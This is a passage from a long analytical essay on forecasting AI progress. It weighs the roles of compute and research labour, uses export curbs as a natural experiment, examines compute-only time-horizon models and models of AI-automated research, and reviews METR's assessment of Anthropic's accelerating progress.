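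contribution to uncertainty = output elasticity × spread of plausible future growth rates

The input with the highest elasticity may not contribute the most to growth. Douglas and Verstyuk derived elasticities of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour from payroll shares. If computing capacity doubles every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, and labour grows by 3% a year, compute adds 0.2 × 34.7 = 6.9 percentage points to the growth of output and labour adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Compute therefore supplies 74% of the growth, although 1% more labour would raise output four times as much as 1% more compute.

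Douglas and Verstyuk call Moore's law the dominant factor in AI progress, but they also consider the importance of labour the most underappreciated point in their results. These claims are compatible because the first is about growth and the second is about elasticity.

An input's contribution to the forecast's uncertainty matters most in deciding how closely to model it. If an input's growth rate is already known, studying it further won't improve the forecast, however large its elasticity. In the example, suppose compute might grow by 15% to 55% a year and labour by 0% to 6%. The range for compute moves output growth by 8 percentage points and the range for labour moves it by 4.8, so compute deserves more attention. But if AI systems might do much of the research, so that labour could grow by as much as 60% a year, the range for labour moves output growth by 48 points, six times as much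 as compute.

Labour growth of 3% a year is far too low for an AI company. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly growth in employees at 2× for OpenAI, 2.4× for Anthropic and 1.4× for DeepMind. The elasticities differ too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives R&D compute an elasticity of 0.45 and labour 0.55. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of R&D with no extra compute. This implies almost the same split, with a labour elasticity of ln 2/ln 3.5, or 0.55.

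The table shows the share of growth in research output that would come from compute if research compute grew 2.7-fold a year and research staff grew 1.5-fold. These are the rough figures used earlier for OpenAI's compute and for staff at leading developers.

| Compute elasticity | Basis | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Payroll in US research services | 38% |
| 0.34 | Computer vision papers | 56% |
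| 0.45 | Greenblatt's model | 67% |
| 0.70 | Budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax | 85% |

Compute supplies more than half of the growth if its elasticity is above about 0.29. If its elasticity is 0.2, labour looks very important at the margin, and at an AI company it would also be the main source of growth.

### The case for compute

Compute has grown much faster than any count of researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×).

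Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. Performance per dollar has doubled every two to two and a half years, a factor of 37 to 90 over the 13 years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the rest to larger clusters and the investment that paid for them. Forecasting compute therefore means forecasting spending as well as hardware.

Compute is also easier to measure. Several of the properties that Sastry and colleagues say make compute easy to regulate also make it easy to forecast. Chips are physical objects with known speeds, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, so it is hard to hide. Two companies can't use the same chip at the same time, so estimates for individual companies have to fit within a world total. Algorithms have no such total, because anyone can use a published one. Sastry and colleagues single out human capital as especially hard to quantify.

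Another reason to model compute in the most detail is that researchers have measured its effect on model performance directly. Scaling laws relate training compute to loss over many orders of magnitude, and no comparable curve exists for the number of researchers. Sastry and colleagues add that scaling laws are less reliable for predicting performance on particular tasks, which can improve suddenly.

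Compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, since researchers use it to test their ideas. So even if half of past progress came from bigger training runs and half from better algorithms, more than half may have depended on compute.

Modelling compute in detail is particularly useful for long forecasts because a few companies dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication, so a forecaster can examine the supply chain for limits that past growth doesn't reveal. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Spending by the largest cloud companies has also been fairly predictable. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that their capital expenditure had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

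Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a simple calculation of when the world's supply of AI compute might limit the leading developers' growth. Suppose the top two start with 20% of that supply and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world total. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from what Epoch AI puts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

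Hiring seems to face no comparable limit. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts no hard limit on the growth in employees before 2033. Compute growth has a foreseeable break and the trend in staff is steadier, which is a good reason to model compute in more detail, at least while people do most of the research.

### What chip restrictions can show

Managers give more compute to promising projects, so most evidence on the effect of compute partly reflects how promising the projects already were. An export rule changes a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of its latest idea, so it comes closer to an experiment.

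Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

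This supports the view that compute matters, but we can't infer compute's elasticity from it because the report doesn't give the share of Moonshot's compute that is overseas. If research speed follows a Cobb–Douglas function and labour is unchanged, halving speed requires losing 63% of compute at an elasticity of 0.7 and 97% at an elasticity of 0.2. Either value could be right.

The release interval also depends on training time as well as research. A training run that takes 60 days on all of a company's chips takes 120 days on half of them, even if the company's algorithms improve as fast as before. Moonshot's expectation may reflect the time it takes to train a model, in which case it would not be evidence about experiments. It is also only a forecast by the company about itself.

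Around the time of the chip rule, OpenAI and Anthropic also started making it harder for competitors to distil their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers facing both restrictions. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If Chinese releases slow down next year, a forecaster who attributes the whole slowdown to compute will overestimate compute's elasticity.

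Distillation biases earlier comparisons in the other direction, because it hides some of the compute used to produce a model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip curbs for the same reason.

Compute shortages may also lead researchers to spend more time on efficiency. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If that is right, and if scarce compute was part of the motive, a restriction on compute would slow a developer less over several years than in the first few months.

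The best use of the new rule would be to compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on overseas chips with those that relied mostly on chips in China, before and after November 2026. Both groups face the same safeguards against distillation, so the difference between them would more closely reflect the effect of compute. The comparison would require data on where each company's compute was located and a way to separate training time from research time.

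### The case against concentrating on compute

An input can look more important than it is because it is easy to measure. Suppose compute and research talent rise together, and a forecaster measures compute accurately but has only headcounts for talent. A regression's estimate of the effect of compute will then include some of the effect of talent, because growth in compute helps predict the growth in talent that headcounts miss.

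Headcounts probably miss a lot about the quality of labour. Douglas and Verstyuk treat the average quality of the workforce as constant, and support this by showing that pay in the relevant occupations has kept a steady premium over average pay since 1970. The assumption is reasonable for a whole country over several decades, but harder to defend for AI companies in 2025. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages that year. A company that pays so much for a few people expects them to contribute far more than their share of the headcount.

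Comparisons between companies also suggest that compute isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta roughly a tenth, more than OpenAI rented in total. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders in language models, with DeepMind apparently behind them in agentic coding and Meta spending heavily to catch up. Google and Meta use much of their compute for other things, such as recommending content, but this doesn't explain how Anthropic kept up with OpenAI.

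Anthropic's example is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it seems. If OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic, and each company's compute quadruples every year, the difference amounts to less than eight months of growth. Talent and methods can decide which company leads at a given moment even if compute accounts for most of the progress they all make over five years. A forecaster who wants to predict progress at the frontier can therefore ignore some differences between companies that would matter for predicting which one will lead.

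Some advances owe little to additional compute. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer used amounts of data and compute similar to those already available. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. Tadepalli objects that R&D compute matters as well as training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and he argues that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's tentative 80% to below half. His argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, but the difficulty it identifies is real, because the contributions of labour and compute are no longer separate if more labour leads a company to buy more compute.

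A detailed projection of compute also can't make up for not knowing its elasticity. If research compute grows 2.7-fold a year and staff 1.5-fold, raising compute's elasticity from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the continuous growth rate of research output from 52% to 82% a year. With the elasticity fixed at 0.45, compute growth would have to fall from 2.7-fold to 1.4-fold a year to change output growth by the same 30 points. Months spent studying chip factories and power stations might narrow the uncertainty about compute growth, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about compute's elasticity.

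### Deriving time horizons from compute

Whitfill and colleagues put so much weight on compute that their main model has no other input. They start from the two equations given earlier:

Y = G(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. G can be any smooth function. These equations give a rule for forecasting the time horizon from compute growth alone.

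Let g be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute, A·C, rises by 1%. Taking logarithms of the performance equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of Y = g × (growth of C + growth of A)

If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E, so

growth of Y = g × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

If a company divides its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total. The equation then becomes

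growth of Y = g × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The last step uses the history. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Their ratio, g × (1 + λ/β), was therefore constant, and if λ/β is fixed, g must have been constant too. Only a power function has a constant g. If G remains a power function, the ratio stays the same in future:

future growth of Y = (past growth of Y ÷ past growth of compute) × future growth of compute

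This rule is convenient because a forecaster doesn't need separate estimates of g, λ and β. For OpenAI, the two growth rates were almost equal, so the ratio was close to 1.

The derivation doesn't prove that compute caused the growth, because staff, data and spending on reinforcement learning also grew between 2019 and 2025. The ratio would include their effects, so a forecast based on it assumes that their growth will slow whenever compute growth does.

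The assumption of constant proportions is also doubtful. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that the error disappears if training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, or if experiment compute's share of the total equals λ/β times training compute's share. They consider both conditions plausible, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with the second. They put λ/β at about 0.95 and elsewhere assume that training takes 10% of the compute, so the condition would require experiments to take about 9.5% rather than the remaining 90%.

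Training and experiment compute may also have grown at different rates, because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's total compute was quadrupling. If training starts with a tenth of total R&D compute and stays flat for a year while experiment compute quadruples, the total grows 3.7-fold, a continuous rate of 1.31. The simplified formula then gives a growth rate for effective compute of 1.95 × 1.31, or 2.6, which is nearly double the 0.95 × 1.39, or 1.3, from the version with separate terms.

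### The test on Llama and Qwen

If G is a power function, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family includes models of several sizes that their developer trained in nearly the same way, so A stays roughly constant while C varies.

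They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also had a direct measurement on METR's tasks, though they consider it less careful than METR's usual evaluations. This gave them 30 data points in total. They fitted the same slope to every combination of model family and benchmark but gave each combination its own starting level.

The common slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different levels (a partial R² of 0.906). Adjusting for the largest Llama model's shortage of data, as described earlier, raised the R² to 0.949.

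The slope, g, was about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.8. Combined with a λ/β of 0.95, this gives a ratio of 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89. The ratio in OpenAI's history was close to 1, which is good agreement for numbers from such different sources.

This is better evidence than the two trends over time, because here compute varied while algorithms and research staff barely changed. But the test concerns only g, the return on larger training runs. It can't show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of the growth in this model. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families. They point out that other models could also have a constant g.

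The line may also bend. Letting the slope change with compute raised the R² to 0.972, and the slope fell as compute increased. If so, each further tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the time horizon by a smaller factor than the last.

### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections through 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would keep rising at the historical rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

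This slowdown is what moves one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that was then one year away on the old trend arrives one year late, and one that was three years away arrives three years late. If the slope also falls with compute, each milestone needs more compute and the delays grow. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay rises from two years to seven.

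Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues make research effort a Cobb–Douglas function of experiment compute and labour, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. Labour has little effect because it enters only through algorithmic progress and grows much more slowly than compute.

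The appendix gives labour an exponent of 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, but their central figure of 0.67 was for compute's share. This may be a mistake, but it has little effect on the result. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the cut is 42% if labour's exponent is 0.67 and 46% if it is 0.33.

OpenAI's compute in 2026 seems to have matched or exceeded the projected path. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI expected computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold, compared with roughly 3.3-fold on the past trend. These figures cover all uses of compute, so R&D compute may have grown more slowly. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports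 that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, although cash burn is a poor measure of compute because partners finance much of the construction.

Plans for later years have grown as well. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute through 2030. In a private presentation from July, which it prepared for a computing deal, the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is 43% higher, though it may cover more kinds of infrastructure. If the increase is real and OpenAI spreads it evenly over the years, the time horizon at each date would also be about 43% longer. At a doubling time of seven months, milestones would arrive less than four months earlier, which is a small change compared with a four-year delay.

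The timing of the extra spending matters more than the total, because the forecast extends the 2029–2030 growth rate indefinitely. An increase concentrated in 2030 would therefore affect every later year. If compute grew 1.8-fold that year instead of 1.5-fold, the time horizon would grow 45% faster from then on. The growth rate comes from a single year of a company's investor projections, which is a weak basis for forecasting the mid-2030s.

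The supply chain provides a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's plans. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But if the leading developers eventually hold most of the world's AI compute, their compute growth has to slow towards the growth rate of chip production. Slowing from fourfold growth to 2.5-fold, the recent growth in chip sales, would cut the logarithmic growth rate by about a third. In the compute-only model, this would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to between ten and eleven months.

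So far, time horizon growth has sped up instead. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. If the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth were close to 1, OpenAI's compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year, far more than the fourfold Epoch AI expected. The new time horizon estimates are uncertain, and gains from reinforcement learning may have raised the ratio, but compute growth alone doesn't account for how fast time horizons have grown.

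The model has no labour input, so it excludes one possible explanation, a contribution from AI systems that do research. Whitfill and colleagues therefore limit their forecast to the period before any "software-only singularity", meaning runaway progress driven by such systems without more hardware. In their version with labour, if research labour grew tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only 26% with a labour exponent of 0.67, or 36% with an exponent of 0.33.

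## Modelling research done by AI systems

When people do all the research, a company adds labour by hiring. Once AI systems do some of the research, better algorithms also add labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. The output of the idea production equation then increases one of its inputs, labour.

Progress could then speed up even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips. It could also slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI labour, or if the company can't run enough experiments.

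### When progress accelerates on fixed hardware

The idea production equation is

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Experiment compute, K, is constant, and labour, L, is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A. Whitfill and Wu derive what happens as A becomes large, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ.

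If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, F. Once F is close to the cap, dA/dt is proportional to A^φ. The percentage growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is then proportional to A^(φ−1) and rises only if φ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, F is K^γ·L^(1−γ), so F^λ contributes an extra factor of A^((1−γ)λ). If σ is above 1, labour eventually replaces compute, F grows in proportion to A, and the extra factor is A^λ.

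| σ | Growth rate of A is proportional to | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A^(φ−1) | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | A^(φ+(1−γ)λ−1) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | A^(φ+λ−1) | φ + λ > 1 |

The first condition is very hard to meet because it requires ideas to get easier to find. The second depends heavily on compute's weight, γ. The table assumes that σ = 1, φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and that efficiency first doubles in 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, where p = φ + (1−γ)λ. The table uses two values of γ, 0.7 from AI companies' budgets and 0.34 from computer vision papers.

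| | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| φ + (1−γ)λ | 0.8 | 1.16 |
| Fifth doubling takes | 21 months | 7.7 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 42 months | 4.4 months |
| Time until efficiency is 1,024 times higher | 20 years | 6.4 years |

In the right-hand column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into nine and a half years. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop applying at some point, for example when algorithms approach a physical limit.

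At σ = 1, the condition becomes (1−γ)·r > 1, where r is the returns to research effort, λ/β. If the weight on compute, γ, is 0.34, r has to be above 1.5, and if it is 0.7, r has to be above 3.3. The usual threshold of r = 1 applies if labour can replace compute. It also applies for any σ if better algorithms let the company run proportionally more useful experiments on the same chips, because both inputs then grow with A. Whether experiments have to grow along with training runs therefore matters as much here as it did for estimating σ.

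These are long-run conditions, and progress can accelerate for a while without meeting them. With σ at 0.7, equal weights, φ at 0.7 and λ at 1, the growth rate would rise by about 21% as efficiency improved sevenfold, and then fall. Acceleration is therefore weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

The opposite can happen early on, when people still do most of the research. If AI systems supply a third of research labour, a 1% gain in efficiency adds only a third of a percent to labour. In the right-hand column of the table, AI would have to supply more than 76% of labour before progress with fixed inputs accelerated.

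### Models that automate tasks

A model that adds AI labour to human labour implies that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Many forecasters therefore divide work into tasks and assume that AI systems take them over one after another.

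Davidson's full takeoff model, published in 2023, links the share of tasks that AI can do to the effective compute of the largest training run. The tasks are complements, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. As AI takes over tasks in hardware and software research, chips and algorithms improve, effective compute grows faster, and AI can do more tasks. Investment also rises as AI becomes more useful.

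The speed of the transition depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate the first 20%. Suppose it takes 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the transition takes 3.7 years. If AI research raises the growth to 100-fold a year, it takes two years.

Epoch AI's *GATE* models a similar loop across the whole economy. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute for running AI determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The extra output pays for more chips, factories, and hardware and software research. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the value of consumption over time.

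In *GATE*, research effort depends on spending, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, and only after the planner has invested the extra wealth. Adjustment costs also slow investment, because the economy can't expand its factories and data centres instantly. These features make the model more suitable for studying growth over decades than for studying a company whose researchers already work with AI every day. The model also has a fixed list of tasks, so no new kinds of work appear as AI takes over old ones.

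### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures model of December 2025 represents the inside of an AI company in more detail. Human and AI coding labour combine with experiment compute to determine how many experiments the company runs. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results, determines how much the company learns from each one:

research effort = number of experiments × research taste

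AI systems improve at both coding and research judgement as effective compute grows. An AI that can do all of a company's coding is an early milestone, and researchers' judgement remains valuable after that.

A shortage of compute limits the number of experiments but not how much researchers learn from each one, which depends on their taste. Suppose taste improves in proportion to A^τ, where A is efficiency, while the number of experiments stays at its ceiling. Progress then accelerates if φ + λτ is above 1, even if σ is below 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, this requires taste to improve by more than 41% each time efficiency doubles.

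Nobody has a good measure of an AI system's taste, so forecasters have to estimate τ largely by judgement. A forecaster can get almost any long-run result by changing τ, which is a serious weakness in a model that otherwise draws on measured trends. But leaving taste out means assuming that AI systems will never design better experiments than people.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

Tadepalli's paper of October 2026 separates two ways in which AI can improve. Efficiency is how much research work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already handle. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both depend on a general level of technology, T:

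efficiency ∝ T^η

share of tasks that only people can do = T^(−μ)

Research raises T through the usual type of equation, with exponents λ and β. The numbers of chips and researchers are fixed. In this paper, σ describes how well one research task can replace another, and it is below 1.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an acceleration, because people become the bottleneck. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research is

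(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do on their own. The paper sets σ at 0.61. At that value, the ceiling is about 6 times the human level if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. The ceiling rises only when AI learns to do more tasks.

Capability alone isn't enough either. Total labour can't exceed the human researchers plus the AI researchers that the company's chips can run, so automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Sustained acceleration therefore requires

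λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first ratio is the return on efficiency and the second is the return on capability. The smaller one determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

Because T has no natural units, the paper estimates each ratio from growth rates. The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour. Four sources, most of them on training and one on the price of running models, give a pooled efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold. The number of staff at AI companies has grown at about 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

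The paper estimates capability growth from METR's time horizon. Human completion times for METR's tasks have a long-tailed distribution. If research work has the same distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the contribution of larger training runs, the return on capability is 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

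| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | — | — | 49% |

According to the paper, 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on ranges the author chose. The order of the two returns is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons, the most closely watched measure of AI progress, would therefore resolve almost none of the uncertainty about whether this loop can sustain itself.

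Efficiency growth is much less certain. One of the four sources, which counts only innovations that help at every scale, puts it at 0.09 a year. Using Epoch AI's best guess that training efficiency grows tenfold a year would raise the return on efficiency to 2.7.

The paper's biggest omission, which it acknowledges, is experiment compute. Suppose labour and experiments combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, compute has a weight of 0.45, and research compute has grown 2.7-fold a year. Research inputs then grew at 0.92 a year, so r is 1.0. With compute fixed, r is multiplied by labour's weight of 0.55, so the relevant return is 0.55, far below the threshold. Efficiency would have to grow more than fivefold a year for progress to accelerate. The even odds therefore depend on the assumption that experiments don't limit AI researchers.

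The time-horizon method is also indirect. Anthropic has taken a more direct approach by sorting its own research and development into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI has automated each one. It published only totals, which Tadepalli could not use.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR looked for the feedback loop inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many of the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They could see scores for unreleased models but, as Lorica notes, did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

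METR's only compensation from Anthropic was free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
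|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

Unreleased models made some difference. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate that lacked the newest internal models was about 1.7×.

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other developers tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. The choice of period may also contribute, since the earlier period includes OpenAI's rapid gains from reasoning models, which raise the industry's starting rate and so lower the ratio. The 1.4× is therefore not simply a corrected version of the 1.9×.

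The redactions cover most of METR's best evidence and include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information was redacted because it could help other developers move faster. I would treat the doubling as METR's expert judgement, supported by a public benchmark trend that is too noisy to establish it alone.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold increase on a logarithmic scale, it multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.67, and everything else multiplied it by 1.14.

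Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public can't follow how METR separated AI's contribution from those of compute and staff, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR does say it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, and that factors other than AI probably contributed to it.

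Steady growth in an input explains steady progress, so an input can explain an acceleration only if it started growing faster or became more productive. Outsiders can roughly check whether hiring was the cause. With a labour elasticity of 0.55, a company needs 3.5 times as many researchers to double the speed of its research. Anthropic's staff was already growing two- to threefold a year, so doubling the speed through hiring alone would have required roughly seven- to tenfold growth in a year, which outsiders would very likely have noticed.

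Experiment compute is harder to rule out. Tadepalli's objection about R&D compute assumes that if AI makes researchers k times as productive, Anthropic also gives them k times as much compute. In the model he uses, the speed of research then rises by

k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

AI labour supplies 55% of the increase and compute supplies the other 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves AI with 44%.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. The difference matters for a forecast when compute stops growing. A tenfold increase in productivity would speed up research tenfold if compute rose with it, but only 3.5-fold if compute stayed the same. Anthropic may also have bought less extra compute than Tadepalli assumes if chips became scarcer or more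 expensive.

Cotra infers from the doubling in the pace of progress how much AI must be helping researchers. In round numbers, if training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of progress, and compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, tripling the speed of research through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. The uplift must then keep growing, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates an uplift of about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's employees informally report.

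The third step may require more than she allows. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, φ is 0.5 and λ is 1. After six months at three times the usual rate, efficiency is three times as high as it would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace then takes 5.2 times the usual research effort. This requires 27 times the usual labour if experiment compute follows its old trend, or 5.2 times the usual amount of both if compute rises in proportion to labour. The employees' 12-fold figure lies between 5.2 and 27, which is consistent with Anthropic having bought some extra compute, though self-reports are weak evidence.

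Other productivity figures are lower but measure different things. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The cause of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before and plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra believes the company has crossed it. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

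### Reasoning training as a rival explanation

According to nostalgebraist's reading of the index scores, Anthropic's acceleration came from reasoning training, which had already given OpenAI the same gain in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's rate has roughly doubled only once. The change at Anthropic also appears in the public version of the index, without any internal models.

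Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were too weak at the time. A new training method can evidently double the rate of progress without much help from AI systems that do research. Epoch AI likewise credits reasoning models with the faster growth it found in most of its capability measures.

METR partly agrees, since it accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. According to Cotra's summary, METR thinks AI is the main reason progress has stayed fast since then. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after its own acceleration in 2024.

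Pretraining loss is a better reason to doubt that reasoning training explains all of the faster progress. It fell faster in 2026 at OpenAI and, less clearly, at Anthropic, and reinforcement learning doesn't affect a base model's loss. If METR is right that training compute did not grow faster, the improvement must have come largely from better algorithms or data. AI systems doing research may have found these, but human researchers with more compute for experiments could also have found them.

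If Anthropic had a one-off gain from reasoning training, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI labour is driving progress and continues to grow, the line should bend upwards, unless limited compute or the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas offsets the effect. In that case, OpenAI should also show a second acceleration, since its researchers rely on AI too. So far the trend in its pretraining loss has bent, but the trend in its capability scores has not. The available year of AECI scores is consistent with growth at anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, which is too imprecise to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

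Experiments can measure AI's contribution without relying on such trends. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

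Because assignment was random, the two groups should differ in skill only by chance. However, the pilot compares one AI model with another, not with unaided work, and covers a single task on which participants can easily measure their progress. It also measures labour productivity, and the effect of a productivity gain on the pace of research depends on the elasticity of labour. If all research work became 1.8 times as productive and experiment compute stayed the same, research would speed up by 38% with a labour elasticity of 0.55 and by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3.

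## What a forecasting method is tested against

Nobody can check a forecast that AI will automate all coding in 2032 until that year, and by then the result will be of little use. Judging the method today requires other evidence, starting with whether the forecast makes any near-term predictions that could prove wrong.

### Dafoe's six criteria for a target

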